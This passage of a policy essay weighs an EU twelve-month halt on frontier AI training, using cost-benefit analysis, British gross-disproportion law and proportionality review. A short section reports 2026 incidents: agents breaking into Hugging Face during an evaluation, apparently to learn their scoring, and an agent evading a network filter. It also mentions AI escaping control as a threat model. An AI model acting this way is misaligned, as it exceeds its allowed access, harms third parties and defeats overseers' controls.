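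Sunstein points out a puzzle in this reply, which is that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has in effect assigned it a very low probability, although the rule is for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities. The philosopher David Resnik offers a way around this by separating plausibility from probability. A threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as a coherent mechanism, an analogy with known events or a fit with established theory. People may accept that a threat is plausible in this sense while thinking it almost impossible.

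Resnik's distinction rules out the phone mast claim, much as the German judges' test ruled out the collider complaint. Neither helps much in deciding whether a halt is justified when experts accept the mechanism but disagree about how likely the disaster is.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law has long weighed costs while leaning towards caution. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when the side of an underground road collapsed on him, and his widow sued. A statute required mine owners to make such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Board had not propped up that stretch of road and argued that it could not be expected to prop up every road in its mines.

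Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The Board had not shown this, so the widow won.

Parliament put the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers risks to the public as well as to workers. The Act leaves the burden of proof with the employer. The European Commission thought the phrase made employers' duties too weak for EU law, but the Court of Justice dismissed its case in 2007.

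This British duty reverses the starting point of proportionality in the strict sense. A court reviewing a ban strikes it down if its burden is excessive, whereas under this duty anyone who creates a danger must adopt a safety measure unless its burden is grossly excessive. A safety measure is therefore compulsory even if its burden somewhat outweighs its benefit.

The Health and Safety Executive, the main British safety regulator, expresses the idea with a disproportion factor, which is how many times larger than the benefit the cost can be before it is grossly disproportionate. Under its guidance, the factor should rise with the risk, including the size of the consequences, but there is no formula for calculating it. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the regulator suggested a factor of 2 for low risks to the public, 10 for high risks to the public,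 and up to 3 for risks to workers.

In a worked example from the Executive's checklist for cost-benefit analysis, a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340 others to varying degrees. The plant will operate for another 25 years, and removing the danger over that time is worth about £9,300. Because the consequences are severe, the checklist multiplies this value by 10, so the company may have to spend up to about £93,000. A factor above 10 is unlikely, according to the checklist.

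The same factors can be applied to the halt, counting only people in the EU and without discounting.

| Disproportion factor | Least reduction in the probability of extinction that makes the halt compulsory |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit analysis) | 1 in 18,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 180,000 |

A factor of 10 would justify the halt under a considerably wider range of estimates, but it would not resolve the experts' disagreement. Someone who expects a reduction of 1 in 1,000,000 would still reject the halt unless the factor exceeded 55.

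Capping the factor at 10 still allows for extinction being much worse than an explosion, because each expected death already counts in the benefit. The top grade in Alexy's weight formula, by contrast, hides the number of victims. The factor only adds a bias towards safety. If it kept rising with the size of the harm, the number of deaths would count twice, and the risk from the phone mast would again justify almost any sacrifice.

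Other parts of the British system are harder to extend. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that an activity should normally be unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. An extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year is ten times that limit, so the regulator would normally stop the activity without weighing costs and benefits. The Executive regards a 1 in a million chance of death a year as broadly acceptable for an individual, but the same yearly risk of extinction amounts to 8,200 expected deaths a year worldwide.

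The Executive also considered a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 intolerable for an accident killing 50 or more people. If the tolerable chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident killing all 8.2 billion people would be about 1 in 820 billion a year. No developer could prove that a new technology was that safe. The Executive wrote this limit for single industrial sites, and extending it to extinction would in practice ban the technology.

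Regulators can enforce the duty of reasonable practicability before anyone is hurt, which is a clear advantage for harms that leave no survivors. In 1993 the Science Museum in London lost a case over bacteria in its cooling towers, and the prosecution did not have to prove that any member of the public had breathed them in. The risk must be real, however. In 2008 the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction of a headmaster prosecuted after a small boy jumped from playground steps, because the prosecution had shown only a hypothetical risk.

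If the duty applied to training advanced AI, a regulator would first have to show that the risk of extinction was real. The developer would then have to prove that the cost of a halt was grossly disproportionate to that risk, which would be very difficult without a reliable probability. The Coal Board lost because it lacked similar evidence, so most of the argument would be about whether the risk was real.

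## Both methods applied to a halt in AI training

The running example left out how much a twelve-month halt would lower the probability of extinction. Researchers have often asked experts how likely extinction is, but rarely how a halt would change that probability.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

In the largest survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The median estimate was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question, and the averages were above 10 percent, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

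The median answer was 5 percent when the question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It was 10 percent when the question was how likely this is to happen because people can't control AI, even though that outcome is only a part of the first and so can't be more likely. Both questions also cover futures in which people lose power but stay alive, and a calculation based on deaths does not apply to those.

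In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction alone, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 percent. The median among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, was 0.38 percent. Both studies predate the AI models of 2026, so the same people might answer differently now.

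*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives two higher figures. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, uses 75 percent in a worked example where developers advance at full speed.

The table shows what share of the danger the halt would have to remove to reach its break-even probability, counting only people in the EU.

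| Estimate | Probability | Share to remove, danger soon | Share to remove, danger in 30 years, 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1 in 68 | 1 in 9 |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | 1 in 540 | 1 in 70 |
| AI researchers in the survey | 5% to 10% | 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 120 to 1 in 240 |
| Samotsvety | 25% | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 590 |
| AI Futures Project | 75% | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 1,800 |

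These shares look small, but a halt in one region may achieve very little. It lowers the risk by roughly the probability of extinction, multiplied by the share of the danger that comes from the halted training runs and by the share of that danger a year of research would remove. If the probability is 5 percent and both shares are a tenth, the halt lowers the risk by 1 in 2,000 and easily passes. If both shares are a hundredth, it lowers the risk by 1 in 200,000 and fails. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so the first share could well be small for a halt in the EU.

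There are no data for either share. Carpenter and colleagues contrast AI with drug regulation, where officials know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often a drug causes it.

### Economic growth against extinction

Economists have built models to find out how much risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper published in a journal the following year, a society chooses how many years to use advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. The society should stop when

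value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

The right side is 10. An average American's year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the left side starts at roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they value life more and extra consumption less.

How fast it rises depends on γ, the rate at which an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. (The UK Treasury's discount formula calls it μ.) If γ is 1, the society should use AI for 40 years, which multiplies its consumption by 55 and carries a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, which carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side falls to 5 and the society should never start, whatever γ is.

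In a second model, the society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the society should accept.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | The same, and AI halves the death rate | Unlimited consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At a γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives justify a large one. Jones explains that deaths from extinction and ordinary deaths are "in the same units", while extra consumption soon adds little benefit.

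Caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk. With unlimited consumption and a γ of 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if death rates stay the same. If AI halves death rates, the lower discount rate instead raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because every later generation would also live longer.

In these models, a society either adopts AI with a fixed risk or never adopts it, which is a different decision from whether to halt training. Jones notes that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024) added the option to pause in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*. Houlden corrected an error in the original code in August 2025, and with the corrected code, pausing for some time is best for some input values.

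### Deaths while medicine waits

The cost of 100 billion euros leaves out anyone who dies because the halt delays medical progress. One way to count these deaths is to use Jones's assumption that advanced AI could cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If a twelve-month halt delays that improvement by a full year, 2.25 million more people die in the EU. The table also shows smaller improvements.

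| Death rate AI would achieve | Extra deaths from a year's delay | Total cost of the halt | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no improvement) | 0 | €100 billion | 1 in 18,000 |
| 0.99% | 45,000 | €280 billion | 1 in 6,400 |
| 0.9% | 450,000 | €1.9 trillion | 1 in 950 |
| 0.5% | 2.25 million | €9.1 trillion | 1 in 200 |

In the last row, the value of a statistical life hardly matters, because the halt both causes and prevents deaths. Half a percent of the population is certain to die because of the halt, so it must cut the chance of everyone dying by about half a percentage point to pass. If that chance is only 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters estimate, the halt fails even if it eliminates the risk.

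The last row is extreme because it assumes that AI would double life expectancy and that the benefits would arrive exactly a year late. Developers could also keep training small, specialised medical models, since the halt covers only the largest runs. But the second row assumes only that AI would prevent one death in a hundred, and even that nearly triples the halt's cost. An official who counts lost revenue but not the harm to patients may be omitting the largest cost.

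The philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on the cost of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, since everyone alive today will die without much better medicine. In many of his models, high probabilities of catastrophe are worth accepting. He also often favours a brief pause after developers have moved quickly to very capable systems. His argument depends on leaving out future generations. For anyone who gives them much weight, extinction would be a greater loss than anything people alive today could gain from speed.

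### What safety spending might achieve

Jones's later paper starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of economic output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person.

In the model's baseline, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of output every year for a decade, without counting future generations. Across ten million simulations with different inputs, the best level averages 8.1 percent. It is zero in a third of them, because the risk is small or the spending achieves too little.

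The recommended spending levels look too high given the model's inputs, at least in the March 2025 draft. At $85,000 of output per person, spending 15.8 percent for ten years costs each American about $134,000. That spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to include only one year of lost consumption, although the plan lasts ten years.

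People should still be willing to pay a lot to remove a 1 percent risk despite this problem, but whether a particular measure is worth its cost depends on how effective it is. At the baseline's effectiveness, spending 100 billion euros would lower the risk of extinction in the running example by only about 1 in 52,000. A halt would have to be about three times as effective per euro to break even, even without counting the harm from delayed medicine.

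### A limit on risk instead of a price

Gan estimates how much a pause changes the probability of catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. His model covers the 18 months in which, at full speed, AI would go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project puts the probability of catastrophe in this period at 75 percent, and thinks strict government limits on each company's risk would cut it to about 40 percent. Gan treats those limits as a twelve-month pause and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger to produce that drop.

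He measures danger as a hazard, the monthly chance of catastrophe if it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the period gives 1.386, which corresponds to 75 percent because 1 − e⁻¹·³⁸⁶ = 0.75. The hazard that one month of pause saves is

*m* × *A* − *w*.

*A* is the hazard still ahead, *m* is the share of it that a month of research removes, and *w* is the hazard of running existing models for another month. At the start, *mA* − *w* is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117.

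A fall from 75 to 40 percent is thousands of times larger than the reduction needed for the halt to break even. If the danger starts at only 5 percent, the same research would cut it to about 1.9 percent, which is still enough for the halt to break even, even if it delays a halving of the death rate.

With the other values fixed, the halt would be worth its cost of 100 billion euros unless safety research were more than about fifty times less productive than Gan assumes. At that break-even point, almost all of the research's benefit would go to offsetting the danger of running existing models for an extra year, and very little to offsetting the financial cost. If the research achieved nothing, the halt would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 75.7 percent.

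This is not independent evidence that a halt works, because the productivity figure comes from a guess about how well government limits would work. It mainly shows that the argument should be about *m*, which nobody has measured.

The best time to pause also depends on *m*. In the model, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, and an ordinary pause that starts after month 15.9 does more harm than good. Pausing at the start is usually best. But if stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless, the best time to pause is after about nine months. Under those assumptions, Gan's result is closer to Bostrom's advice to advance first and pause later.

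Gan mainly studies a risk ceiling, which caps the monthly hazard, combined with a deadline, which allows no advance to arrive more than a year late. The deadline exists because a rival could overtake the developer during a longer delay. The final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

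One policy comes close to that limit. The developer puts all its computing power into safety research for a year and then follows its original development path. Because computing power doubles every six months, the developer then needs only an eighth of it for that path instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. Customers get nothing in the first two years and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services overall.

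A ceiling on the hazard doesn't require putting a price on human life, and Gan reports the lost services and the remaining risk separately. The ceiling resembles the chosen level of protection in EU law. But somebody has to choose the level and estimate the hazard every month. Gan's ceiling, which he sets close to the AI Futures Project's example, allows three companies a combined hazard of almost 5 percent a month. Over a year, that would amount to a 45 percent chance of catastrophe, thousands of times the risk of death that British regulators would normally let an industry impose on a member of the public.

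### What the pauses of 2026 taught

OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some work in 2026, a small test of how much developers learn during a halt. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

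METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. METR learned this from records of the attack, and might have learned it without a pause in training.

Despite these lessons, another failure occurred on 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest run. An agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards. In terms of the option-value example, the first pause was a test that missed at least one fault.

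Neither company appears to have published what its pauses cost. Both kept selling their existing models, and the first pauses lasted weeks, so the pauses are weak evidence of what a year-long halt would achieve. Still, they are a reason to doubt that time alone would make AI safer. Researchers would probably learn more from a halt that required them to answer a list of questions before training resumed than from one that ended on a fixed date.

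### Whether rivals slow down as well

A halt in one region could make developers elsewhere speed up or slow down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks). In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to favour speed and makes disaster more likely. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect the result to be harmful on balance. A firm that drops out would still suffer the disaster if a rival caused it, as UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, explains.

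In this model, one firm's believable promise to slow down leads its rivals to slow down too. If governments respond in the same way, an EU halt could reduce the danger by more than its direct effect. But restricting resources can increase the danger when there are few firms, because it leaves each firm with less to put into safety. A halt on large training runs may avoid this problem, since developers keep their computers and can use them for safety research.

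In other models, the answer depends heavily on what each side believes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which a permanent race can be sustained if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has governments choose between a complete pause and a race with an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to pause. It also counts subordination to a victorious rival as a loss, so a government that fears defeat enough may race despite the danger.

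Even a joint halt can leave considerable danger if one side does less safety research. In a scenario with slower AI progress, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a three-year mutual pause leaves a 10.3 percent probability of global catastrophe, of which 8.9 percentage points come from the country that is behind. If that country matches the leader's safety research, the total falls to 1.5 percent. An agreement that covers only training would miss most of this reduction.

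### The halt in court

Suppose the EU adopts the halt and a developer asks the Court of Justice to annul it. Protecting the population's survival is a legitimate aim.

Suitability is harder to establish. For the German nuclear phase-out, it was enough that the law reduced the danger within Germany. Closing a German reactor doesn't make a French one more dangerous, but American developers might speed up if European ones stop. The challenger would argue that the halt only moves training elsewhere.

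The legislature could answer that rivals may slow down too. It could also ban EU sales of models trained elsewhere during the halt, which would give foreign developers a reason to comply. The judges would probably ask only whether the legislature's view was manifestly wrong, without deciding which prediction was better. That test is easy to meet if officials have studied the question, but the legislature would have serious difficulty if nobody was planning a large training run in the EU anyway.

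On necessity, the developer would propose milder measures. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) describes one in which developers move computing power from customers to safety research while new capabilities arrive on schedule. In the paper, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller. A pause that moves research computing into safety cuts the 75 percent to 15, so the milder measure is less effective. But if the legislature had aimed only to reduce the danger by 30 percent, the milder measure would be enough and the halt would be unnecessary.

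A risk ceiling would also burden developers less, because it would stop only those who exceed it. But the regulator would have to measure the hazard itself, whereas under a halt it would only have to check that nobody is training a large model. An argument about enforcement, like the one that saved the EU's ban on treated seeds, could therefore help justify the halt.

The developer might also point to the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But that power concerns models on the EU market, and the danger may arise earlier, while a developer is training or testing a model privately.

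In the final weighing, the weight formula gave a tie when the evidence was plausible, so the legislature may choose whether to halt training. The evidence about AI is probably plausible. Unlike in the collider case, many specialists describe a mechanism in which a capable model pursues goals its developers did not intend and escapes their control. In the Hugging Face attack, agents acted outside the limits set for them, which supports one step of that account but does not show that such behaviour could end humanity.

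The developer's best argument may be the harm to patients whose medicine would be delayed, rather than its own lost profits. A halt could fail, as the English sandeel closure did, because officials overlooked one interest. This could happen if they counted lost revenue but ignored delayed medicine. They wouldn't have to put a monetary value on the delay, but they would have to consider it and explain why the halt was still justified. The judges could also uphold the halt but require compensation for a small company that it would ruin.

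In *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), Claudio Novelli and colleagues propose using a proportionality test much earlier, when officials assess an AI system. The AI Act sorts systems into broad risk categories, mostly by what people use them for. Novelli and colleagues instead build a scenario for each system, using a framework from climate science that considers the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how people might respond. They then apply the proportionality test to balance the values at stake.

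This would help with a system such as a hospital chatbot, because officials can find out which patients use it and what happens when it is wrong. It could also have officials record the interests that a court would later look for. The scenario is less informative for a halt, because everyone is exposed to extinction and experts dispute how well people could respond to an uncontrolled AI.

### The two methods side by side

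The table compares the two methods on the same twelve-month halt.

| | Cost-benefit analysis | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs needed | The cost of the halt, deaths from delayed medicine, the value of a statistical life, a discount rate, and the change in the probability of extinction | A legitimate aim, a credible account of the danger, a study of milder measures, and an assessment of acting and not acting |
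| Treatment of scale | The loss grows with the number of deaths, so it matters who counts | The top grade is the same for 500 deaths and for extinction |
| Treatment of uncertainty | A range of probabilities gives a range of results, often on both sides of the break-even point | Judges require a credible danger and then leave most disputes to the legislature |
| Who decides | Officials, using values and probabilities that analysts or politicians chose | The legislature, with a court checking for serious errors |
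| Verdict on the halt | Passes if it lowers the risk by 1 in 18,000, or by about 1 in 200 if it also delays a halving of the death rate | Probably stands if officials properly assessed the consequences |
| What would change the verdict | Evidence about how much a year of safety research achieves, or how many lives the delay costs | An overlooked interest, an equally effective milder measure, or proof that the halt would achieve nothing |
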